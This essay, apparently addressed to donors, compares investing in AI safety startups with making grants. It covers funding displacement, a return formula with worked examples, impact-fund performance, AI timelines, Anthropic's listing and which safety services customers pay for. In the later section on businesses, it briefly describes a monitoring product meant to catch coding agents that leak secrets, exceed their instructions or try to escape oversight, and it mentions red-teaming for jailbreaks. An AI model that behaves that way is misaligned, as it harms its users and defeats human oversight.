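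Goodfire's success may also make later companies easier to fund. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. Venture firms that see a possible $5 billion sale will probably look harder for the next interpretability startup, so a donor who invests in it will add less than a donor could have in 2023.

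### Help other than money

An investor who displaces another investor's money may still offer something that investor would not, most simply speed. Alignment teams often raise too little money too late and lose research time to fundraising, according to *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A specialist who already understands the work can decide after one or two meetings. Speed matters less as an advantage when ordinary firms also move fast, as they evidently did with Goodfire.

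Investors also introduce companies to customers. DNV, which certifies equipment and processes in safety-critical industries, put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, and Juniper's co-founder Griff Bohm expects DNV's expertise and reach to help the fund's startups grow. That could be valuable to a company selling monitoring software to factories or shipping firms. But the partnership is just starting, and a founder's account of an actual sale would be much better evidence than an investor's hope.

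Hiring is similar. A safety company's scarcest recruits may be experienced alignment researchers, and a specialist investor is more likely to know them than a general venture firm. But Goodfire's most important match, between McGrath and the two other founders, came about after he wrote a document expressing many of the beliefs they held, and Contrary Research's account doesn't credit any investor with it.

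Help with resisting commercial pressure is harder to get elsewhere. In a comment on Ho's 2023 post, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a company that tests the most advanced models might find many more customers for tests of ordinary ones. Another might sell a product to pay for safety research, then move its best people to the product because the company's survival depends on it. Each step would be easy to justify at the time, and some investors would have joined only for the product. Hobbhahn advised taking money only from funders who fully understand and accept the mission.

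Hobbhahn gave that advice two years before Apollo announced its own seed round, so he wasn't flattering his investors. But he was still predicting how much a sympathetic investor would help, and the real test comes when a company has to turn down a large contract. The investor then needs enough votes to affect the decision. Menlo took a board seat with Goodfire's Series A. A specialist who holds a few percent can argue with the founders but cannot outvote a lead investor who wants to change course.

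None of these founders has estimated how much an investor's help was worth. A donor could do so with the same method used for money. If an introduction brings the monitoring company a customer three months sooner, the donor can count the incidents prevented in those three months. The donor would leave out any help that Lightspeed would have given anyway.

### Funders who wait for one another

The same test applies to grants, which also have a problem that people in the field call "funder chicken". Suppose two funders both want a research project to happen, and either could pay for it. Each would prefer the other to pay, because that leaves it more money for something else, so both wait while the researchers spend months writing applications.

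Venture investors have a reason not to wait. Those who waited on Goodfire in 2025 faced a price six times higher in 2026, or no chance to invest at all. A donor who waits to fund a nonprofit faces no such penalty, and may save the whole cost of the grant if another funder steps in. SFF's evaluators have reportedly been less willing to recommend a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. That is sensible for each funder, but if Coefficient then turns the project down, it may get nothing from either.

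Timaeus, an alignment research group, received its first $143,000 in August 2023 from people who recommend grants on Manifund's behalf. SFF gave it $455,000 a few months later, Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in 2025, and in 2026 it merged into Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Since SFF was interested so soon afterwards, Timaeus would probably have found money eventually without the first grant. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says that grant let the team start months earlier. If so, the first funders should take credit for those months, but not for everything Timaeus did later.

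One remedy is to repay the first funder. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a larger one later gives it $500,000, the larger funder could also reimburse the small one. This would make projects that Coefficient is likely to support more attractive to small donors. SFF already has a similar arrangement, in which selected people make quick "speculation grants" and can get their budgets back.

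A grant can also displace another grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab, secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from several large funders, including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences. If another donor gives it $1 million, FAR.AI may ask Coefficient for $1 million less next time. The donor has then in effect given the money to Coefficient. It will stay in the field, but it could sit unspent for a while because Coefficient is so short of staff time.

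Applicants don't always give a reliable picture of how much they need a grant. *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, by a grantmaker who works partly on animal welfare, reports that groups sometimes tell him they will have to lay off staff or even collapse without his money. In some cases his funding didn't change and neither happened. He also tends to learn bad news about an organisation from other people before the organisation tells him. Startup founders have the same incentive to make each investor feel indispensable, but they also have an opposite incentive to make the round look so popular that the investor hurries.

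### Where the money would have gone otherwise

Many advocates of safety startups would answer the displacement argument by pointing to the funding available to companies. Ho argued in 2023 that for-profit companies could draw on a different pool of resources and grow without depending on donors' generosity. In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes, who have helped train founders at the education nonprofit BlueDot, put 2025 venture investment in AI at around $190 billion. Safety companies received about a third of 1% of that, based on New Market Pitch's estimate for safety deals that year.

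The argument depends on what each dollar would have done elsewhere. Suppose a typical safety grant does one unit of good per dollar, and the venture firm's next-best investment, perhaps in office software, does none:

- A nonprofit that spends $10 million of grants and does 1.2 units of good per dollar produces 12 million units. Other grantees would have produced 10 million with the same money, so the net gain is 2 million.
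- A startup that spends $10 million of venture money and does only 0.3 units per dollar produces 3 million. Nothing of value is lost elsewhere, so the net gain is 3 million.

The startup does a quarter as much good per dollar and still does more good in total. This is a good reason for a founder to take venture money, but it gives a donor no reason to invest alongside a venture firm that would have filled the round anyway. The argument supports the donor's investment only when that investment brings in venture money the startup would not otherwise have raised, for example by paying for the prototype that persuades a firm to lead the seed round.

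Philanthropic money is also less scarce than it was when Ho wrote. If large funders have trouble finding enough good projects, an extra grant displaces less than a full unit of other work per dollar. In the example, the nonprofit becomes a better choice than the startup once other grantees would do less than 0.9 units.

People are scarce too, and startups hire them from the same places as nonprofits. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo, joined Goodfire, which also employs people who left nonprofits they had founded. Mawby and Landes acknowledge that part of their case assumes startups add people to the field rather than just moving them between organizations. If a startup hires a researcher who would have done more useful work at a nonprofit, that loss offsets some of the benefit of the venture money.

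The usual objection to this argument is that the company may end up serving other ends. One commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay wrote that safety companies have a very bad record of sticking to their purpose and almost always make things worse. Another worried that more reliable AI would remove one of the few things slowing its development. If either commenter is right about a particular company, its value per dollar in the example is negative, and cheap capital lets it do more harm. At −0.3 units per dollar, the startup's $10 million would do 3 million units of harm.

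The essay concedes that many startups that begin with a strong safety thesis will drift into capabilities work or neighbouring markets. A reply to the first commenter names Anthropic as the strongest example, since it began as a safety company and now speeds up the development of the most advanced AI, but argues that there are too few cases to call this a pattern. The essay adds that researchers living on grants can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out. But when that happens, only the grant is wasted, whereas a successful company that changes its purpose keeps growing.

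### Questions to put to a founder

A donor can learn a lot by asking a startup directly whether it would be funded anyway, and should check the answer with at least one other investor and one funder who turned it down.

- Who else has offered to invest, how much, and on what terms? Is any of it in writing?
- If I don't invest, will the round be smaller, later or the same? When does your current money run out?
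- If the round is already full, whose share would shrink to make room for mine?
- Who turned you down, and what reason did they give?
- What would you do with my money that your lead investor would not pay for?
- Have you asked for a grant for the same work, and is a funder waiting to see whether you raise the money from investors?
- What has an existing investor done for you besides paying? Which customer or employee came through them, and when?
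- Who would you be hiring, and what would those people do otherwise?
- What is the largest contract you would refuse on safety grounds, and who on your board could overrule you?

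## What returned money is worth compared with a grant today

An investment can do good twice, once when the company spends the money and again when the donor gives away whatever comes back. To compare it with a grant, the donor needs a common unit. A convenient one is the good that a dollar does today in the best grant the donor can find, which counts as 1. A dollar invested in a startup is then worth

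aE + R

- *a* is the additional share, the fraction of the dollar that the company would not have raised from anyone else.
- *E* is the enterprise impact of each added dollar, as a multiple of what the grant would do.
- *R* is the expected multiple of the dollar that comes back, times what a dollar will be worth when it does.

In the Mind Ease study, aE is TPP's impact return of 30%, and R is 1 because TPP assumes that returned money does as much good as donated money. R is much harder to estimate for AI safety.

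### A worked example

Suppose the monitoring company has a 20% chance of returning ten times the donor's money after seven years, and otherwise returns nothing. The expected multiple is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The donor also thinks that a dollar given to AI safety in any year does 15% more good than a dollar given the year after. A dollar given in seven years then does 1/1.15⁷, or about 0.376, times as much good as a dollar given today, so R is 2 × 0.376, or about 0.75.

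Suppose also that other investors would have supplied 80 cents of each dollar, so a is 0.2, and that the company does as much good with an extra dollar as the best grant, so E is 1. The total is 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95, just below the grant. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | aE | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Others would have supplied all the money | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
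| Nobody else would have invested | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| The company does 0.3 times as much good as the grant | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| The company does twice as much good as the grant | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 10% chance of success | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 30% chance of success | 0.20 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| The money comes back after four years | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| The money comes back after ten years | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
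| Discount of 5% a year | 0.20 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Discount of 30% a year | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The investment would match the grant if a were 25%, the chance of success were 21%, or the discount were 14%. Nobody can estimate any of these that precisely, so a total of 0.95 is effectively a tie. E can also be negative, for example if the company's work made dangerous AI more capable. If E were −2, the total would fall to 0.35, even with R unchanged.

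Companies with a high a also tend to have a low expected multiple. A company that nobody else wants to fund has a high a, but other investors may have turned it down because they expect to lose money. Suppose a is 0.8 and the expected multiple is also 0.8, so the donor expects to lose a fifth of the money. The total is then 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. A popular company with an a of 0.05 and an expected multiple of 2 comes to 0.80. On these numbers, the donor does more good by backing the company with the lower expected return, provided that it would do as much good per dollar as the best grant.

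### Holding an index fund and giving later

A donor who wants to give later could invest in an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of listed companies, instead of a startup. At 7% a year, a dollar in the fund grows to $1.61 in seven years, which is worth 0.60 at the 15% discount rate. That is well below the startup at 0.95 and the grant at 1.

Of the 0.75 that the startup returns, the index fund would have returned 0.60, so only 0.15 is a reason to choose the startup over the index fund. The other 0.20 of the startup's advantage is aE. People who argue for recycling sometimes count the whole return in the startup's favour, which is right only if the donor would otherwise have given the money away immediately.

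Investing in an index fund and giving later beats giving now whenever the fund's return is higher than the discount. At a discount of 5%, the index fund is worth 1.14, compared with 1 for a grant today, so the startup has to beat 1.14, and it does at 1.62. At 30%, the index fund is worth 0.26 and the startup 0.52, so the donor should make the grant.

An index fund has another advantage that the calculation leaves out. If an excellent grant turns up or AI timelines suddenly shorten, the donor can sell their shares the next day, whereas money invested in a startup is tied up until the exit.

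### What venture and impact funds have earned

An expected multiple of 2 over seven years is a return of 10.4% a year. The returns of past funds give some idea of whether that is realistic. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds, all started between 1995 and 2014. Impact funds were those that stated a social or environmental aim as well as a financial one.

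| | Traditional funds | Impact funds |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return, mean | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Annual return, median | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Money returned per $1, mean | $1.51 | $1.17 |
| Money returned per $1, median | $1.22 | $1.10 |
| Value relative to the S&P 500, mean | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Value relative to the S&P 500, median | 1.09 | 0.97 |

The annual return here is the internal rate of return, the yearly growth rate that makes a fund's payouts match what investors put in. If the donor's money did as well as the average traditional fund, R would be about 0.57 and the total 0.77. If it earned the average impact fund's multiple, R would be 0.44 and the total 0.64. A figure of 1.00 against the S&P 500 means that investors got about as much as they would have from an index fund, so on average impact funds gave a donor no higher R than an index fund would have.

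Much of the raw gap comes from differences in when and where the funds invested. After Barber and colleagues adjusted for industry, starting year, region and how many funds the manager had run before, impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than other funds. Investors seem to have expected some of this. About 3,500 investors' choices among the funds open to them imply that they accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 points lower in exchange for impact. For development organisations and foundations, the figure was 3.4 to 6.2 points.

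These averages are a rough guide to a safety startup's returns. Annual returns were available for only 76 of the 159 impact funds. About 6% of the impact funds focused on information technology, compared with 45% of the traditional funds, and 23% invested mainly in Africa, compared with 2%. A fund that backs AI companies in San Francisco and London looks more like the traditional group, so that group's higher average may be a better guide. But a few funds with very high returns raised that average. Twenty-two of the group's funds started in the late 1990s earned more than 100% a year, while the median fund returned $1.22 per dollar.

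Barber and colleagues could not see when money went in and out of each fund, which made it difficult to adjust for risk. Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022), in *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, collected these cash flows for 94 impact funds, about half of them directly from the funds. They compared the impact funds with American venture funds, and then with a group of funds matched to each impact fund by type, starting year and approximate size.

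Venture funds tend to rise and fall more sharply than the stock market, so part of their return in good years is a reward for market risk, which an investor could have taken more cheaply with listed shares. After removing that part, Jeffers and colleagues found that impact funds fell short of public markets by $0.45 per dollar invested, venture funds by $0.44 and the matched funds by $0.31. A direct comparison of impact and matched funds, however, found no statistically significant difference. The published version, summarised in Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024), came to the same conclusion with cash flows up to 2021.

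The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Impact funds earned less than venture funds, but they also took less market risk, and Jeffers and colleagues excluded funds that openly aimed for below-market returns. Neither study gives a donor much reason to expect an average impact fund to beat an index fund. *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds* (2025), a broader review, also describes venture capital's record as mixed, though buyout funds and private debt did well. So an investor who expects a multiple of 2 from safety startups is claiming to choose investments better than most professionals do. Without that skill, the case for investing depends on aE.

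### How long the money is out of reach

The 15% annual discount combines several guesses, and the number of years it applies depends on liquidity, meaning how soon the donor can turn the holding into cash. Seven years seems reasonable, because many of Anthropic's first investors will have waited about six, and few startups will ever grow as fast. Anthropic raised its first large round in 2021 and listed on 19 November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, though the restriction could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027.

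Investors in a private company can sometimes sell their shares to one another before an exit, but the company can often stop them. In May 2026, Anthropic warned investors that any transfer of its shares without board approval was void, Caproasia reported.

A sale to a larger company can come much sooner. OpenAI's leaders were discussing buying Goodfire less than three years after it was founded. If the monitoring company returned the same expected multiple after three years, R would be 1.32 and the investment would beat the grant even if a were zero. But early buyers usually pay less than ten times the seed price unless the company is doing extraordinarily well, so an estimate that assumes a shorter wait also needs a lower multiple.

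### If advanced AI arrives first

Many donors worry most about the period when AI systems become able to do the work of the best human experts, because mistakes made then may be impossible to correct. Money that arrives afterwards may come too late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress down. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

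Suppose the donor takes the middle of that range, 50%, and thinks that money returned after such AI arrives will do no good. If the 15% discount covers everything else, R falls by half to 0.38, and the total drops from 0.95 to 0.58. At 35% the total is 0.69, and at 65% it is 0.46. These totals favor the startup because they leave out the chance that such AI arrives between 2028 and 2033.

Even under slower forecasts, a seven-year startup investment would pay out too late. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) forecasts that AI will do almost all AI research by about 2032, and an investment made now would pay out in late 2033.

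The forecasts are unstable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo had by April 2026 moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. The biggest reason for the latest change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. If that estimate turns out to be wrong, the forecast could move back. A donor might therefore average several forecasts, but the resulting discount would still be well above 15% a year unless most of the weight went on dates after the mid-2030s.

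Donors have two reasons to discount returned money less. First, if governments or companies slow AI development, the important period will last longer, and money that comes back in 2033 may still be in time. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown. Second, money could buy far more safety research once AI systems can do the research themselves, since a donor could then pay for computing instead of spending a year hiring people. But safety researchers are still trying to work out whether anyone could trust that research, so relying on it would be risky.

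Short timelines also make a grant less valuable. Eighteen months of salaries paid from January 2027 would run to the middle of 2028, and in the fastest scenarios some of the work would come too late. The monitoring company would spend the donor's investment over roughly the same months, so short timelines lower the value of the grant and of aE by similar proportions, and lower R by much more.

### How much other money arrives

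Later money is also worth less if other donors have already paid for the best projects. As a rule of thumb, suppose each doubling of the field's funding adds the same amount of good. Then one more dollar does half as much good when total funding is twice as large. If funding doubles over seven years, this effect alone discounts later money by about 10% a year, or 22% if funding quadruples. The true fall is probably smaller, because the rule assumes a fixed list of projects, while a growing field also produces new teams worth funding.

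Anthropic's listing is the main reason to expect a large increase. The filing it made public in October 2026 showed that its seven co-founders held about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Their pledge to give away 80% of these shares was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month after the filing, the company went public at $83 a share, which made the pledge worth $112 billion.

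The founders' pledges may be the least dependable part of the money. The filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, without legal force, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares. Two other sources are firmer:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not announced when the fund will begin to pay out.
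- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by TechCrunch's estimate, and the company's matching contributions would add roughly $53 billion. The company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for one to newer staff.

If 5% of the employees' pledges and the match went to AI safety, that would be $3.8 billion, about twice what thirteen safety funders expected to give in 2026. The money would start to arrive in 2027, years before the monitoring company's investors received any. A donor who invests today to give in 2033 would be giving when money is likely to be plentiful instead of now, when it is relatively scarce.

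But less money may arrive than these figures suggest, or it may arrive more slowly. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third day of trading at $87.64. At that closing price, the company's and its employees' commitments were worth an estimated $144 billion, down from about $156 billion at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement, so money can stay in them for a long time. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that getting so much money to good projects is hard. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

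The amount a startup returns and the value of each returned dollar also both depend on AI share prices. Safety startups will probably do best when AI companies are booming, but then Anthropic's staff and other donors will have plenty to give, so a returned dollar will be worth less. If AI shares crash, a returned dollar will be worth more, but the startup will probably have little to return. An investor who multiplies the expected multiple by the average worth of a later dollar will therefore overestimate R.

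### Jaan Tallinn's policy

Tallinn, the SFF funder, has invested first and given later for longer than almost anyone else in AI safety. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A in 2021, according to the EA Forum, and took part in the $580 million Series B. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

He gives three reasons. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in most alternative histories he can imagine, venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start. How much he gives depends on how rich he is. His giving is needed more if AI progresses faster, which is also when his AI shares are worth the most.

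In the calculation, the first reason means that a was close to zero, so nearly all the value lay in R. The last reason means that a returned dollar is worth more than average in the cases where it comes back. For example, if the monitoring company succeeded only in futures where a dollar was worth 0.5 instead of 0.38, R would be 1.0. A boom has the opposite effect by making other donors richer. Tallinn's reasoning was probably stronger in 2021, when few people who cared about AI safety held valuable AI shares. Someone who adopts the same policy now would join thousands of Anthropic employees whose wealth already rises with fast AI progress.

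Longterm Wiki's *Series C* page puts Anthropic's value at $550 million in its Series A and about $1.5 trillion at its listing, a roughly 2,700-fold increase. Even if later rounds diluted the first investors by three quarters and they waited six years for a return discounted at 15% a year, R would be close to 300. A donor who expected at least a one-in-300 chance of such a result could have justified investing on R alone. But few companies grow this much, and a seller of safety tools has a much smaller market than a developer of general AI models.

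Tallinn concedes that illiquidity is a large constraint. Before Anthropic listed, he said his policy of investing in startups and redistributing the money doesn't work very well if timelines are very short. When asked why SFF could not make some grants that its evaluators wanted, he named liquidity and cryptocurrency prices among the reasons, though he added that SFF's published figures left out about half of his giving. So his wealth had grown on paper, but he could not give some of it away when grantees could have used it.

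The main objection to the policy is that buying shares endorses the company. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work he thought increased the risk of catastrophe, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn had similar doubts and discussed them at the time with two prominent critics of AI development, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says it still isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined, though that could change.

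Another critic argued that safety donors should have agreed not to help start another company building frontier AI. Tallinn replied that Anthropic would have raised as much money anyway, perhaps at a higher valuation. He allowed that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit its first staff, and he thinks the founders wanted to keep venture firms' profit motive from shaping their early strategy. If either is true, a was more than zero, and the result depends heavily on whether E was positive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. Someone who thinks this makes a catastrophe more likely could enter an E so negative that even a return of 300 would not offset it.

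Tallinn also admits that the choice looks different as a policy than as a single decision. Any one investor may be easy to replace, but he, Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, have all followed similar policies. If investors who reason the same way make the same choice, each should consider the effect of all of them investing, and a is larger for the group than for any member. Dai doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this argument to work, and bases his own case on the signal and the conflict of interest.

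This objection applies less to a donor who buys shares in the monitoring company, because endorsing the company is part of the aim. The donor still has a conflict of interest, and might hesitate to say publicly that the software misses dangerous behaviour. Coefficient Giving avoids this problem by giving its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, but that leaves no returns from them to spend on AI safety. One critic suggested that Tallinn should publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, which would be easy for him and would help people deciding whether to work there.

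### Macroscopic's Anthropic shares

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is another early investor that now gives on a large scale. It bought Anthropic shares in the Series A and Series B, when it was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, which uses another of the nonprofit's former names, records that it had already committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021 and had around $200 million in assets in July 2022.

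Macroscopic, which gave about $30 million in 2025, expects to grow significantly beyond its current maximum of $100 million a year, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It funds work on animal welfare as well as AI, and backs some safety startups. The rise in value of its Anthropic shares probably explains much of this growth, but Macroscopic has not said how much of its spending comes from them. If most of it does, the money took about five years to reach grantees in large amounts, and its largest effect will come after 2026.

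Macroscopic is a nonprofit, so it can't later decide to keep its gains, but a private investor can. A one-in-five chance of the investor doing so would lower R from 0.75 to 0.60, and the total from 0.95 to 0.80.

### Tax

The calculation so far treats a dollar given and a dollar invested as equal, but Manifund estimates that an American donor in the top tax bracket could grant $1.59 for the same after-tax cost as investing $1. How much this favours the grant depends on what happens when the investment pays off. American donors can often give away shares that have risen in value, deduct the full market value and pay no tax on the gain. A donor who does this gets the deduction seven years late, but on a larger sum. Only the aE part is then divided by 1.59, because the company's own work earns the donor no deduction. The total falls from 0.95 to 0.20/1.59 + 0.75, or 0.88.

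If the donor has too little taxable income by then to use the deduction, the whole 0.95 is divided by 1.59, which leaves 0.60. Someone who earns a high salary now and plans to retire early should therefore lean towards giving now. If the donor invests through a donor-advised fund instead, grants and investments both come out of pre-tax money, and the total is 0.95 again.

Many of the new AI donors are placing their shares in donor-advised funds, so they will already have taken their tax deduction when they choose between a grant and a startup. They then have no tax reason to prefer either one or to hurry. But the discount for delay applies to money left in the fund as well as to money in a startup.

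## Which safety research has paying customers

A startup can return money to its investors only if customers pay for its product or a buyer of the company expects that they will. Much safety work is a public good, meaning that nobody can limit it to people who pay and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published proof about when a training method produces honest AI would be an example. Monitoring software is excludable because the seller can limit it to subscribers, although adding one more subscriber costs almost nothing.

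A seller may be able to withhold a product from people who don't pay and still find no buyers. A business will pay much more to avoid harm to itself than to avoid harm to strangers. Economists call the benefit to strangers a positive externality. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* lists positive externalities as one of four barriers that keep the British market below its potential.

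A donor can ask whether the seller can withhold the work from people who don't pay, and whether the buyer bears the harm that the work prevents. Suppose a business that uses AI agents has a 1% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $2 million and cost other people $50 million. Monitoring that halves this chance saves the business an expected $10,000 a year and saves everyone, including the business, $260,000. If the monitoring costs $40,000 a year, the business won't buy it, even though the total benefit is more than six times the price.

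| Work | Can the seller withhold it? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | Partly | AI developers |
| Evaluations | Yes, until someone publishes them | Partly | AI developers, governments, donors |
| Interpretability tools | Yes | Partly | AI developers |
| Agent monitoring | Yes | Mostly, for everyday failures | Businesses that use agents |
| Testing for insurers | Yes | Up to the policy limit | Insurers and the businesses they cover |
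| Certification | Yes | Often not | Businesses that need to reassure customers |
| Verification of where AI runs | Yes | Governments do, chip owners mostly don't | Governments, or companies under a legal duty |
| Formal verification of code | Yes, except for open-source parts | Mostly | Owners of valuable software |
| Alignment theory and published research | No | Only a small part | Donors, governments |
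| AI welfare studies | No | No | Donors |
| Public advocacy | No | Only a small part | Donors |
| Scrutiny of AI companies | Partly | No | Donors |

### What AI developers pay for

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. AI developers pay for it because a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, can embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. But if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. Developers will therefore probably pay much less for red-teaming than it is worth to the public.

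A red-teaming startup also competes with its customers. Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which has hundreds of participants, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined. The company met the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that tests its safeguards against biological weapons. A startup hoping to sell Anthropic the same service would now have to outperform that system.

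Developers also use outside evaluators, who measure what a model can do and whether it misbehaves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Apollo generally asks to be paid fair market value and refuses any payment that depends on the result, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

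Under its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, but caps this income at 10% of its revenue. It must therefore raise at least nine dollars elsewhere for every dollar it earns from developers, however much they want its services. FAR.AI often can't discuss these contracts because of confidentiality agreements, which helps explain why prices for such work are hard to find.

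Interpretability tools could help a developer find out why a model misbehaved, and perhaps correct the problem. Goodfire sells such tools, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and some of them have large interpretability teams. A startup that depends on these customers could lose much of its revenue if one of them does the work itself.

### Businesses, insurers and governments

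Many more businesses use AI agents than train models. Apollo Research sells them Watcher, a monitoring product for agents that write code. Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that one part of Watcher blocks undesirable actions or steers the agent back on track, and another lets customers examine past failures. Apollo wants Watcher to catch agents that leak secrets or exceed their instructions, and eventually agents that try to escape oversight. A customer clearly suffers when an agent leaks its passwords, so monitoring is probably the easiest kind of safety work to sell. The market is also crowded, with nearly 60 companies selling AI security products, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*.

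Insurance could make some businesses pay for protecting other people. In the example above, suppose a court would hold the business liable for the $50 million of harm to others, and its insurance covers up to $10 million of such claims. Monitoring would save the insurer an expected $50,000 a year. The insurer could require the software, or lower the premium for customers who install it, and either would justify the $40,000 price. But the policy would still not cover most of the harm, and a disaster that bankrupted the business and its insurer would leave nobody to pay for the rest. Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and there are none for the catastrophes that worry safety donors most.

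Businesses buy certification mainly to reassure others. Apollo is itself a customer, since it is working towards certificates for its information security and its management of AI. A certifier can easily withhold its mark from those who don't pay. But because the buyer wants to pass, it may prefer a lenient certifier unless its own customers can tell lenient certifiers from strict ones.

Governments have the strongest reason to pay for preventing large-scale harm, because their citizens would suffer it. They can also buy research and publish it for everyone to use. The British government's AI institute contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI. Startups can win such contracts, but the contracts depend on political priorities and a few officials'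 budgets.

Technology for verifying where AI runs depends even more on governments. It would let an outsider check where advanced chips are, or what they are computing, so that a government could enforce export rules or an international agreement. A company could sell the devices or software for this, but chip owners gain little from being watched. Manifund suggests that government contracts could pay for verification technology before regulation arrives. An investor in such a startup is largely betting that a law or treaty will create its market. A grantmaker might pay for a prototype anyway, because governments may be more willing to agree to rules they know how to enforce.

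### Startups that prove code is safe

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every case, while a software test checks only the cases somebody thought to try. Specialists used to need months or years to write such proofs by hand, so few businesses outside fields such as aircraft controls paid for them. AI has made the work much cheaper, and two startups announced funding for it in autumn 2026.

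Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million from Jaan Tallinn's investment firm and others, according to *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026). Engineers give its tool a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. AI then searches for a proof, and a separate checker that uses no AI accepts or rejects each step.

Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2023, attackers took more than $60 million from Curve and other projects by exploiting a flaw in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, had accidentally introduced the flaw. Sequent has since proved that users of one type of Curve pool can't take more than a set limit from depositors. Depositors would bear much of the loss from another attack,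 but Curve still has a good reason to pay for this work, because most depositors would soon leave an exchange that lost their money.

&Truth raised $70 million, about 32 times as much as Sequent, before it had announced a product, a price or a customer. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports that the money came from unnamed leaders in AI safety and venture capital. The company, a public benefit corporation, plans to release its foundational libraries as open source, so it will need to charge for something else. It may charge for what it calls a specification factory, which turns a business's requirements into statements precise enough to prove. The seed round is evidence that investors expect &Truth to find customers, whereas Sequent already had a paying customer when it raised its round.

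Both companies could make software harder for AI-assisted attackers to break into and help people trust AI-written code. But a proof shows only that code follows a rule somebody wrote down, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will not deceive its users" as a rule about code. Sequent's other founder, Ramana Kumar, knows this problem well because he studied how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has also published work on using language models for formal verification, so these startups may end up competing with the companies whose models they use.

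### Whether a paid evaluator can be independent

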